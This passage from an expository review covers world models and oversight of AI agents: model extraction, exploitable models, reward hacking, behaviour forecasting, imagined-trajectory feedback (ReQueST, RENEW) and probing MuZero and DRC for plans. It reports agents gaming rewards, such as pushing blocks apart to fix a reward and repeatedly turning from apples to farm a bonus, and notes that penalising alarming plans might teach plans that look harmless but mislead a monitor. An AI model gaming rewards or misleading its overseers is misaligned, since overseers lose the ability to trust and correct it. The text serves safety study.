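Richens and colleagues think their theorem helps safety. People may need to oversee agents in domains that nobody knows how to model, and the theorem guarantees that a capable enough agent contains a model of its domain. The algorithm for extracting this model needs only the agent's choices, so it works even when a company keeps the weights private. The guarantee also gets stronger as agents get better at long tasks.

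Extracting the model is hard in practice. A map with 1,000 positions and 4 actions has 4 million possible transitions. With 20 attempts, even an overseer who halves the range of k with each question needs up to five questions per transition, or up to 20 million in all. The robot must also accept goals such as "climb this kerb at most 13 times in 20", which no delivery company would train it to do.

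The overseer also has to supply the list of states. In the vault example, she could ask how likely a sequence of actions is to leave a screen in front of the camera only if she had already thought of that state and could specify it. The theorem gives no method for finding important states she has not thought of.

A further difficulty is that the algorithm recovers the true probabilities, which it can do because the agent is competent. An overseer would often rather know where the agent's expectations are wrong. Richens and colleagues note that the same algorithm returns the agent's own model if the agent is nearly optimal by the standards of that model. But then she has to assume that the agent acts on a model, which for a model-free policy is the point in doubt. They are also clear that the theorem does not show whether an agent uses the encoded model to plan. (Researchers look for such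 implicit planning by inspecting trained networks.)

Finally, the extraction takes the goal as an input, so it doesn't reveal what goal the agent has learned. If the delivery robot has learned to take parcels to lit porches, the overseer could recover a perfect model of its streets and still not know that it has learned this.

### How search magnifies error

A planner's model is easier to find, but searching with it creates a problem that a check of average accuracy can miss. Suppose every available plan is truly worth 0, and the model's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The search picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one the model overestimates most. On average, a single plan is estimated at 0, the best of 10 at about 1.5, and the best of 1,000 at about 3.2. With a million plans, about as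 many as in the ten-step search described earlier, the best is estimated at about 4.9, even though the model is no less accurate.

This can lead the agent to reject good plans. If the agent also considers a plan that is truly worth 2, and the model evaluates it correctly, at least one of 10 worthless plans will still look better about one time in five. With 1,000 worthless plans, this is almost certain.

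The calculation exaggerates the danger in some ways. Plans that share most of their steps also share most of their errors, so a million plans do not provide a million independent chances to be wrong. Real plans also differ in value. If true values vary as much as the errors do, the best-looking of 1,000 plans has, on average, a forecast value of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. More search still leads to better behaviour in this case, but an overseer who relies on the forecast will expect twice as much as she gets. She should trust a forecast less when a large search selected the plan than when somebody chose it in advance.

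### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their true values. Suppose the delivery robot can take the road or cut across a muddy field. In reality the road policy is worth 8 and the field policy 3. If the model leaves out the mud and gives them values of 7 and 9, it is exploitable. A model that halved every true value would get the numbers wrong but would not be exploitable, because the ranking would stay the same.

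Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the agent has a rich set of policies to choose from. A set is rich if it contains some policy and every policy that differs from it only by sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities in each state. On such a set, every imperfect model is exploitable unless the policies have the same order of value in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of the two.

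The proof uses small adjustments to a policy. Suppose that making the robot slightly more likely to enter the field raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality. The model then wrongly ranks a policy adjusted slightly in that direction above one adjusted slightly the other way. Ruling out every such error requires the direction of steepest improvement to be the same in the model and in reality throughout the region. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region forces the same ranking everywhere.

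Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because the theorem also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed distance of the best one. It holds for nearly deterministic policies too. But it doesn't cover short lists, such as when an overseer lets the robot choose only among three vetted routes. A poor model may well rank three routes correctly if their true values are far apart. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe a task with three policies that every possible model ranks correctly. One always earns the full reward, one never earns anything and one is in between. They leave open which conditions make an imperfect model safe for a short list in general.

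### The link to reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave a matching definition of reward hacking in 2022. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when two reward functions for the same environment, such as the one engineers wrote and the one they intended, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. In the example, we can keep the true environment, including the mud, and define a new reward that scores each state and action by how much more often the field policy visits it than the road policy does. Under this reward, the field policy does better than the road policy, as it did in the faulty model. So an overseer who has thoroughly checked the reward function can still see behaviour that looks as if a bad reward function produced it.

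The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every left turn and another gives 1 for every right turn, whatever the robot's position. The two functions give different scores to a robot that always turns left, but no error in the world model could cause that difference, since the rewards don't depend on where the robot ends up. A perfect world model would therefore eliminate model exploitation but not all reward hacking. The same theorem about reversed rankings covers both problems, and an earlier result by Skalse and colleagues on the inevitability of reward hacking is a special case of it.

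### A safe planning horizon

A reversal between two nearly equal policies matters little. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore define a looser standard. A model is ε-exploitable only if some policy leads another by more than ε in the model and trails it by more than ε in reality. They then calculate how far ahead an agent can look before a reversal of that size becomes possible:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

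In this formula, δ is the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones, rather than a failure rate as before. If a climb succeeds with probability 0.70 and the model has 0.71, the distance is 0.01. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and the horizon is 1/(1 − γ), so a discount γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps.

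For ε = 1, the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is 11 steps with δ = 0.01 and 101 steps with δ = 0.0001, so making the model a hundred times as accurate extends the horizon only about ninefold. For a robot that decides once a second, 101 steps last less than two minutes.

The formula follows from a limit on how wrong the model can be about any single policy. At horizon h, the error in a policy's value is at most

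h(h − 1)δ / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal of more than ε in both directions requires the model to be wrong by more than ε about at least one of the two policies. With h = 11 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 1.1/1.1 = 1, so no reversal can be larger than 1.

A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes stricter as the horizon grows, because the maximum total reward grows too. If the overseer instead tolerates reversals of up to a tenth of that maximum, the same limit allows plans of about 12 steps for δ = 0.01 and about 1,100 for δ = 0.0001. Whether accurate models allow long plans therefore depends partly on how large a mistake the overseer counts as serious.

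The guarantee is hard to use because δ is set by the worst state and action, including any the robot has never encountered. Suppose the model is very accurate everywhere except in a flooded underpass, where it is completely wrong. Then δ is 1, and the safe horizon for ε = 1 drops to 2 steps.

However, actual reversals can be far smaller than the theoretical limit. Bhamidipaty and colleagues worked out four small examples with a horizon of 10 steps. In one, the model's error δ was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a limit of 8.79. In another, δ was only 0.64 but the largest reversal was 4.35. A third model, with δ at 0.14, had no reversals. Some environment reaches the limit exactly, so no smaller limit would hold in general, but the size of a model's error poorly predicts how badly the model will rank policies in a given task.

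All these results assume finitely many states and actions, so they do not directly cover models that predict video or continuous positions. They show that a badly ranked pair exists but not how often a search will find one, which has to be measured in experiments on trained agents. They also concern only errors in predicted transitions, not the errors of memory, evaluation or execution that Yu also covers.

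### A model-free policy trained in a simulator

The definition of exploitation also covers agents that do not plan. If engineers train a model-free robot in a simulator, the simulator is the imperfect model and training is the search. Choosing the best of 1,000 policies by simulated score favours policies that benefit from simulator errors, just as choosing the best of 1,000 plans favours plans that benefit from model errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues say their definition covers this "sim-to-real" failure. Dreamer's actor can exploit model errors in the same way, because it learns from imagined trajectories.

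A small network may not meet the theorem's condition that the available policies form a rich set, because it cannot adjust its action probabilities in every state independently. The theorem would then not apply, but the network would not necessarily be safe. In the paper's four examples, a single number controls the whole policy, and two of the four models still produce reversals.

A model-free robot that learns on real streets avoids model exploitation because driving into mud lowers the reward it receives. It can still hack a badly written reward, and it has to make its mistakes on those streets.

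The extraction theorem also applies to a robot trained in a simulator, but the model it recovers may be a model of the simulator. If the robot can climb a wet kerb 95% of the time in simulation but only 60% in reality, a policy that is highly competent in simulation will encode a success rate close to 95%. Extraction could expose the mistake, though an overseer who still has the simulator can find it more easily by comparing the simulator with records of real trips.

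A planner with the same error predicts 95% each time it considers the kerb, so engineers can detect the error by comparing its forecasts with how often it fails. They can't do this with the model-free robot because it makes no forecasts. However, the model-free robot's search ended before it left the laboratory, so engineers can test the finished policy on real streets. The planner is still searching when it acts, so on a street where nobody tested it, it may choose a plan that relies on an error in its model.

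## Experiments on predicting and reviewing behaviour in advance

An overseer cannot test a planning robot on every street, but she can try to predict what it will do before it acts. She can read the plan it has just made, or run a copy of the robot in her own world model and see where it goes. Running a copy also works on a robot that doesn't plan. Researchers have compared the two methods directly in one game. In other experiments, they have had people judge imagined behaviour before an agent carries it out.

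### Forecasting a Sokoban player

The direct comparison, by Chung and colleagues (2024), used agents that played Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent.

Two of the four agents, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly using a learned world model. MuZero searches that model by a fixed rule, while Thinker learns from reward which moves to try in it. The other two agents were DRC, which plans implicitly, and IMPALA, which does not plan.

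For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a predictor, a separate neural network that forecasts the agent's behaviour. In one task, it predicted the agent's next five actions, and a forecast counted as correct only if all five were right. In the other, it predicted whether the agent would enter a marked square, a harmless stand-in for events an overseer would want to be warned about.

In the paper's inner-state approach, the predictor also receives the agent's plan (for MuZero and Thinker) or its neuron activations (for DRC and IMPALA). With 50,000 training examples, access to the plan raised the predictor's accuracy on MuZero's next five actions from 40% to 87%. If mistakes on the five actions were independent, accuracy on each action would have risen from about 83% to 97%.

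Activations helped much less with DRC and IMPALA. Bush and colleagues later got a similar result when they trained simple classifiers on DRC's internal state to predict its action one to ten steps ahead, which beat the baseline only slightly. DRC forms plans, but it can hold several possible paths at once, and its state usually doesn't make clear which one it will follow.

To test the simulation approach, Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model of Sokoban, ran the agent inside it, and used its actions there to predict its actions in the real game. This approach doesn't use the agent's internal state, yet for DRC and IMPALA it worked better than reading their activations. A likely reason is that the overseer only has to predict the next board, and can then run the agent on it to get the harder part of the forecast, the agent's next action.

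The jump from 40% to 87% therefore shows that a planner is much easier to predict for an overseer who can read its plan and has no good simulator. It doesn't show that agents without explicit plans are hard to predict, because an overseer with a good simulator, a copy of the agent and time to run it can forecast them too. Simulating a planner like MuZero takes longer because it has to search again at every imagined step, but its current plan is already available to read.

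Simulators are seldom perfect, so Chung and colleagues ran three further tests with degraded world models. Plans were more robust than simulations for predicting actions. This makes sense if a planner acts on its plan even when the model behind it is wrong, because the plan is then still a good guide to the next few actions, whereas a bad simulator puts the agent in situations it will never meet. Neither method was clearly more robust for predicting whether the agent would enter the marked square. That depends on where the agent's actions take it, which a plan made with a poor model may get wrong. The marked-square result matters for oversight because a supervisor usually cares more about whether the robot will end up in the road than about its exact sequence of turns.

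The experiment favoured the planners in one respect. Chung and colleagues added an extra term to the planners' training so that their world models would reproduce the visible board. Standard MuZero has no such term, so engineers would have to choose to add one to a real system. The results of Hamrick and colleagues suggest that doing so would have little downside.

Sokoban is also easier to forecast than a street, because the whole board is visible and a given move always has the same effect. The predictor was a network trained on 50,000 examples of the agent's behaviour, so the results do not show how well a person would predict the agent's behaviour from the same plans. The agents' rewards did not depend on the predictor's output, so training did not reward them for misleading it. If engineers penalized a delivery robot whenever its plan alarmed a supervisor, training might favour plans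 that look harmless but no longer match what the robot does.

### A world model that belongs to the overseer

The simulation approach depends on a world model that belongs to the overseer and that the agent never consults. Errors in this model can mislead the overseer, but unlike errors in the agent's own model, they don't change what the agent does. Suppose the delivery robot's model leaves out the water in a flooded underpass. The robot's plan will show a dry road, and a supervisor who reads the plan will see nothing wrong. A separate model trained on other data might show the robot stalling. If that model has errors, she will worry about a stall that never happens or miss one that does.

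Later researchers have been keen to give the overseer a world model, mainly because testing robots is slow and can be dangerous. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted a video generator to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would see after each movement. The policies they tested turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These policies learned from human demonstrations, not reward, so they are not strictly model-free in the sense used here, but like model-free policies they produce no forecast that a supervisor could read.

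A test starts from a real or edited image of the scene. The policy chooses its movements, the video model generates the resulting view, and the policy reacts to that view. A person then watches the eight-second video and marks it as a success or a failure. Choromanski and colleagues checked the results against more than 1,600 trials on real robots. On familiar scenes, the simulator accurately ranked eight versions of the policy, although it predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. They also changed the background, added soft toys as distractions or asked for an unfamiliar object. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, but this figure is rough because it is based on only four kinds of change.

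The videos also gave some idea of why a policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. Other edited scenes contained hazards. When the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand, and when the robot had to close a laptop, it did so with scissors inside. The team then built both scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour. These are useful discoveries about policies that have no world model of their own, but they are selected examples, so an overseer cannot use them to estimate how many hazards the simulator would miss.

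The simulator also sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else, and contact with small objects is hard to simulate. Eight seconds is short too, since a delivery robot could spend that long waiting at a kerb.

A policy's success rate in a world model can be roughly right even when the simulated robot fails in the wrong way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested seven other world models for this problem. They ran five robot policies on twenty RoboTwin tasks, both in each world model and in RoboTwin's own simulator, which served as the reference. One of the policies, Fast-WAM, makes no video predictions at run time. Experts labelled each failure as a planning failure, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution failure, such as dropping the right one.

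The world models' estimates of how often each kind of failure occurred were off by between 15.9 and 33.5 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is inevitable because policies behave differently from run to run, but running the reference simulator twice produced a difference of only 6.1 points. The models were even worse at showing where in a task each policy tended to fail. The best correlation with the reference across policies was 0.095, compared with 0.903 between two sets of reference runs. In a task that involved arranging blocks by size, Fast-WAM failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In one world model, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on that model would have worked on placing the block, although grasping it caused more failures.

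Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene that make a policy fail. In one case, turning a bottle from −60° to −80° reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, the models understated the size of the change in 95.2% of comparisons. These errors are unsafe because they make a policy look more robust than it is. All the pairs came from places where the reference success rate had shifted by at least 30 points, so the test doesn't measure how often a model predicts a danger that isn't there.

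These findings do not contradict those of Choromanski and colleagues, who mostly measured success rates and whose simulator was not among the seven. Together, the results suggest that an overseer's model can be good enough to rank policies or find a hazard worth testing on a real robot, and still be a poor guide to why a policy fails or how close it is to failing.

An overseer can also use its own model while the robot is running. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns to recognise approaching failure by training on successful and failed attempts. A second component forecasts the effects of the actions a robot policy proposes, so the monitor can raise a warning before the robot moves. The forecasts are in a learned representation instead of pictures, so a supervisor would receive an estimate of risk but couldn't see what failure was predicted.

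### Asking for judgements on behaviour that never happened

A supervisor who can see imagined behaviour can judge whether she would want it as well as predict it, and an agent can learn from her judgement before it has done any harm. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method called ReQueST based on this idea. It starts with a world model learned from recorded experience. An algorithm then composes short imagined trajectories, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A reward model learns to predict the labels, and a planning agent uses both models to choose its actions.

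Most imagined trajectories would be a waste of the user's time, so ReQueST composes four kinds that are likely to be informative. One kind is chosen to make several copies of the reward model disagree. Another has the highest predicted reward, which tends to expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly likes. A third has the lowest predicted reward and so shows the user what the model takes to be unsafe. The last is simply unlike anything the user has labelled before. In each case the algorithm looks for the trajectory τ that maximizes

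J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory serves its purpose, p is its probability according to the world model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 2 and p = 0.1, while a bizarre one has J = 5 and p = 0.001. With λ at 0 the bizarre one wins by 5 to 2. With λ at 1 the scores are about −0.3 and −1.9, so the user sees the ordinary one.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on three tasks, using simulated users who always gave the correct label. In one task, an agent had to cross a square to a goal while avoiding a trap. The agent started in the corner far from the trap during training, but close to the trap in the test. ReQueST learned to classify all the unsafe positions correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baseline methods, which asked for labels only on positions the agent had visited, did not learn to identify any unsafe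 positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The queries with the highest predicted reward were also useful, because they exposed an error in the reward model. Early in training, its data included neutral positions on the way to the goal and good ones inside it, and it extrapolated that positions beyond the goal would be even better. An agent that followed this reward would have run straight past the goal. The algorithm showed those positions to the simulated user, who labelled them neutral, and this corrected the error before any agent acted on it.

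The perfect score deserves somewhat less weight because the task suited ReQueST. Reddy and colleagues wrote its world model by hand and let the algorithm query any position in the square, whether or not the agent could reach it. They also made the training and test environments differ in a way that made querying unvisited positions essential. When they tested the reward models in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes worse. It did outperform them in a car-racing game with a learned world model. Realistic trajectories worked best there, partly because a person would struggle to interpret unrealistic ones.

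In ReQueST, the agent plans with the same model that generates the trajectories for review. This helps because the supervisor judges the same kind of future that the agent will later compare, but it also means that the model's errors mislead both of them. If the model shows a muddy field as firm ground, the supervisor approves the crossing and the agent plans it, and neither discovers the error until the agent's wheels sink into the mud.

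### Apples at the edge of a cliff

The first ReQueST experiments had no human participants. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the idea with paid contractors and a more demanding environment. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena in first person and had to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two apples lay in the open, and the third was behind a gate that opened when the agent stepped on a button. In one version the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off the edge.

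Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena while trying not to fall, and a world model learned from their recordings to predict the next images. Contractors then watched short imagined clips and drew a curve under each one, high when the agent approached an apple and at the bottom when it came too near the edge. They drew 500 curves for clips of random movement and 200 for clips with especially high or low predicted reward. Drawing all 700 took ten hours.

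The finished agent planned by simulating 128 sequences of 100 actions and picking the one with the highest predicted reward. It carried out the first 50 actions of that sequence, then planned again. On average it ate two of the three apples. The comparison agent, a model-free policy called R2D2, ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. Across arena sizes, ReQueST involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls in training, all of them accidents by the contractors. Leaving these accidents out of the data did not significantly change how safely the agent behaved.

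Another version of the arena tested tampering. The distance between two red blocks determined the reward for R2D2, a standard agent. R2D2 pushed the blocks apart, which fixed its reward at a high level for the rest of the episode, and it hardly learned the task. The ReQueST agent did learn the task, because its reward came from the contractors' curves, and the contractors had marked going near the blocks as bad. Rahtz and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if people can recognize tampering when they see it.

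These results are good evidence for reviewing behaviour in imagination but weaker evidence for planning agents, because the two procedures differed in more than whether the agent planned. R2D2 learned by trial and error in the real arena, while the planner's dangerous experiments took place in a learned model. A model-free policy would also avoid the 900 falls if engineers trained it inside that model, using a reward learned from the contractors' judgements. Reddy and colleagues note that the learned reward can in principle train any kind of reinforcement learning agent.

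The planner did have an advantage when something went wrong. In one case, the agent turned away from an apple in plain view. Rahtz and colleagues examined the imagined sequences it had rejected and found that some went to the apple, but the reward model had failed to respond to it. They could also load the world model with the situation in which the agent had failed, steer through it with a keyboard and watch the predicted reward change. A model-free policy leaves no rejected sequences to examine, so an engineer would have needed to study its weights or run further experiments to find out whether it had missed the apple or undervalued it.

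This kind of examination showed that the agent was exploiting its reward. Engineers had added a bonus of 100 points for eating an apple. The program counted an apple as eaten when the predicted reward rose above a threshold and then dropped suddenly, as it would when an apple vanished. The agent learned to walk up to an apple, turn sharply away and look back again, collecting the bonus each time. The bonus rule was ordinary code that no one had approved by looking at clips.

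Rahtz and colleagues had hoped to use the learned model to check the finished agent before releasing it into the arena as well, but the model was not good enough. Apples disappeared and reappeared, and over long sequences the scene could turn into a jumble of colours. The team ended up choosing the reward model's settings by how well the agent performed in the real arena, which they point out would not be an option in a real-world task. Planning was also slow. With 50 machines working in parallel, the agent took about 15 minutes to play an episode that a person could play in about 15 seconds. Video models have improved a great deal since 2022, as the DeepMind robot tests show, but an eight-second preview still covers only part of a delivery.

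### Repairing the model with judgements of realism

In both ReQueST studies, the feedback trained the reward model but did not change the world model. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead corrects the world model, using judgements of which of two imagined trajectories is more physically realistic. The aim is to remove the errors that lead to model exploitation.

The question put to the supervisor makes a large difference. For example, one route through a maze might take seven steps along the corridors, while another takes three because it passes through a wall. A supervisor asked which route is better at reaching the goal may well choose the shorter one, and a reward model trained on that answer would encourage the agent to keep using the faulty wall. A supervisor asked which route could really happen would obviously choose the seven-step one.

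To turn such answers into training, the method compares how probable the world model considers each trajectory. Write ℓ(A) for the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each step of trajectory A. The predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

For a single step, this reduces to A's probability divided by the sum of the two. If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.6 to passing through it, it predicts that a person will choose stopping as the more realistic only 25% of the time. When the person chooses stopping, training makes stopping more probable in the model and passing through less probable.

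One answer contains very little information about how a whole world works. In small puzzle environments, a model that learned from preferences alone needed about a million answers to become as accurate as one that learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. RENEW therefore begins with a model that has already learned from recordings, and puts its questions where they are most useful. It keeps three copies of the model and asks mostly about situations in which the copies disagree. With 1,600 answers, it improved the accuracy of predicted moves in mazes of every size tested, and by more than the same number of questions spread evenly:

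| Maze | Before repair | Questions spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

In the 10 × 10 maze, if errors were randomly distributed, a plan of ten moves would have been entirely correct about 27% of the time before the repair and about 75% afterwards. A planner would probably do worse, since its search may favour moves the model still gets wrong. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the model's errors and uncertainty but did not test how an agent would behave when planning with the repaired model.

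In Sokoban, RENEW improved the existing model, while evenly spread questions made it slightly worse, apparently because training on the model's own poor predictions overwrote things it had learned correctly. But in two tasks with continuous movement, evenly spread questions gave better results than RENEW when each question compared two candidates.

A program, rather than a person, answered all of these questions by comparing each imagined step with the true one and always picking the closer match. Human judges would be slower and would sometimes disagree. Bhamidipaty and colleagues expect people to be good at noticing crude errors, such as objects that vanish or pass through walls, but do not claim that people could correct subtle physics this way. Judgements of realism also could not help with the missing diamond, because the footage predicted for the screen plan is perfectly realistic.

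## What inspection of trained networks shows

An overseer with access to a trained network can inspect it for a plan. In MuZero she knows where to look, because engineers built the search and the model as separate components. DRC, which plays Sokoban, was built with neither, so researchers first had to show that it formed plans. They have done so, and DRC's plans are in some ways easier to read than MuZero's.

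### What MuZero's model learns to predict

During training, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play and runs its model through the same actions. At each step, it trains the predicted reward to match the reward the agent received and the predicted policy to match how often the search visited each action. It trains the predicted value to match the discounted rewards over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them. Training does not compare the model's hidden state with the agent's observations.

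Researchers call the ideal product of such training a value-equivalent model. Take a policy and a value function v, and add up what the policy earns over k steps:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv(sₖ)

A model is value-equivalent for a given set of policies and value functions if it gives the same expected total as the real environment for all of them. It can represent the intermediate steps in any way.

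Suppose the delivery robot can reach a customer along a canal or past a school. Both routes take three steps, give no reward on the way and end in a state with a value of 8. With a discount of 0.9, each route is worth 0.9³ × 8, or about 5.8. A value-equivalent model may use the same hidden states for both. If it does, an auditor who inspected the plan would find the 5.8 but nothing about a school. She could still read the planned actions, such as "left" and "straight on", and trace them on her own map.

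Editing the reward also becomes harder. If the city bans robots from the school's street, the new reward depends on a difference that nothing in training required the model to keep. MuZero's model is tied to the reward it was trained on. Planning for any reward, which Murphy counts among the strengths of decision-time planning, requires a model trained without one.

### Where the model is accurate

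In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to value equivalence. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so any sequence of actions has one true total reward. The model's error is the difference between that total and the model's prediction.

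The errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened, up to ten steps in the first two games and five in Breakout. They grew even when the models were used to evaluate the agent's own policy, which had generated their training data, so the models were not fully value-equivalent even for that policy.

The model made larger errors on action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. He et al. tested this by ranking every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole (256 of them, since the cart can only go left or right) and of four actions in the other games by how likely the agent was to take them. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behaviour had become more deterministic.

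Another test used copies of each agent saved at different points in training. Each model evaluated the policies of earlier and later copies, and every model was most accurate about the policy from its own point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies, so an agent searching with an early model could come across a much better policy and fail to recognise it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the rewards to differ much.

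The last experiment measured how far the model supports planning. To isolate the model's contribution, the team replaced the value network with random play inside the model, then ran the search with and without the policy prior. Without the prior, the search worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, the search did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though the gain was much smaller than with a perfect model. In Breakout, it did no better than the prior alone. The simulated paths in Cart Pole had smaller errors when the prior guided them.

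Besides saving time, the prior therefore gives some protection against model exploitation by keeping the planner close to its past behaviour. Weakening a strong prior, which the cancelled parcel seemed to justify, would send the search towards actions on which the model is least reliable.

He et al. studied three small games, and they warn that their conclusions do not carry over directly to planners whose models learn from additional training terms. But their results fit those of Hamrick et al., who found that MuZero usually performs almost as well when it acts without search. He et al. suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a richer way to represent values and policies, and only to a limited extent by finding better plans.

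### What an audit of such a plan would reveal

An auditor would probably want to see the hidden states as places instead of lists of numbers. The obvious method is to record the hidden states and the robot's location as it drives, then train a decoder to predict the location from the hidden state. A finding in *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) suggests that this could fail.

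Researchers trained MuZero, with hidden states of only four numbers, on MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. They then plotted the hidden states for one successful drive in two ways. In the first, the network encoded every real observation. In the second, it encoded only the first observation, and the model predicted all the later states from the actions. Although both paths represented the same drive, the predicted states occupied a completely different region from the encoded ones, and the same thing happened repeatedly in other runs. MuZero's training objective has no term that keeps the predicted states close to the encoded ones.

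A plan consists almost entirely of imagined states, so a decoder trained on encoded states would therefore have to read states unlike any it had learned from. The auditor might do better to train the decoder on imagined states, running the model along recorded trips and labelling each state with the robot's true position at that moment. De Vries and colleagues instead propose adding two penalties to the model's training. One pulls imagined states towards the encoded ones. The other requires the model to reconstruct the observation, much as Chung and colleagues did when they wanted readable plans in Sokoban.

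The same plots also show that the encoded states preserved most of the information about the car's position and speed, although the model wasn't trained to preserve it. States lay close together if the car could soon get from one to the other. But position and speed both matter for getting up the hill, so the plots don't show that a model would keep something with no bearing on reward, like the school.

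Even with a working decoder, the auditor could check only part of the plan. If the robot forecasts a reward of 6 for the route it takes, she can wait and compare the forecast with the actual reward. She can't do this for the routes it rejects, and the results of He and colleagues suggest that those forecasts are the most likely to be wrong. A robot could have a long record of accurate predictions about its usual streets while badly misjudging the quiet lane it always avoids.

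### Finding a plan in a network without a planner

DRC's layout makes it convenient to inspect. Its hidden state has the same shape as the Sokoban board, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers, and the network runs through its layers three times before every move.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets the result influence what it does. To look for the first of these, they used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from a network's activations while the network itself stays fixed. For each possible answer k, it computes a score

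scoreₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score wins.

Researchers have to decide in advance which facts to look for. Bush and colleagues chose two, both about a single square. One is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers are known once an episode ends, so the team recorded 3,000 episodes and labelled them afterwards.

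A probe with 32 input activations and five possible outputs has only 160 weights, too few to compute much on its own. Bush and colleagues still compared it with a baseline probe that received only the contents of the square. They scored both by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. When predicting pushes from the middle layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. The baseline scored 0 for three of them and 0.31 for the fourth, and rose only to about 0.4 when it also received the contents of the surrounding squares.

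The answers for all 64 squares make up a map of arrows. The arrows usually join into routes that lead from boxes to targets, and the routes take shape over the first few steps of a level. Several routes grow at a time, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. The routes also change. In one example, the map first showed a direct route that turned out to be blocked and then a longer one that was open. In another, the agent switched which target it would push a box to.

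Levels with a long corridor gave the clearest evidence that these changes involve looking ahead. One box and target are at the corridor's entrance, and another pair is at its far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, making the level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for up to five steps before its first move. The agent solved at least half the levels without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed to wait three steps to do so when it was fourteen squares long. In the examples they plotted, the planned route grew backwards from the far end until it reached the entrance, and then the plan for the first box changed.

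DRC's plan is better thought of as a marked map than as a list of moves such as "left, left, up, right". Probes used to look for such a list by reading off the next ten actions barely beat their baseline, even though they had 64 times as many weights as the probes that read single squares. An overseer can see where the boxes are meant to go, but often can't tell in what order the agent will move them.

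### Redirecting the agent

A probe that predicts well shows that the information is present in the network. It doesn't show that the network uses it. To find out, researchers change the activations and see whether behaviour changes to match. Bush and colleagues did this by adding a probe's weights for one answer to the activations at a square:

g′ = g + wₖ

If k is "never", the network should then act as if it had no plan to use that square.

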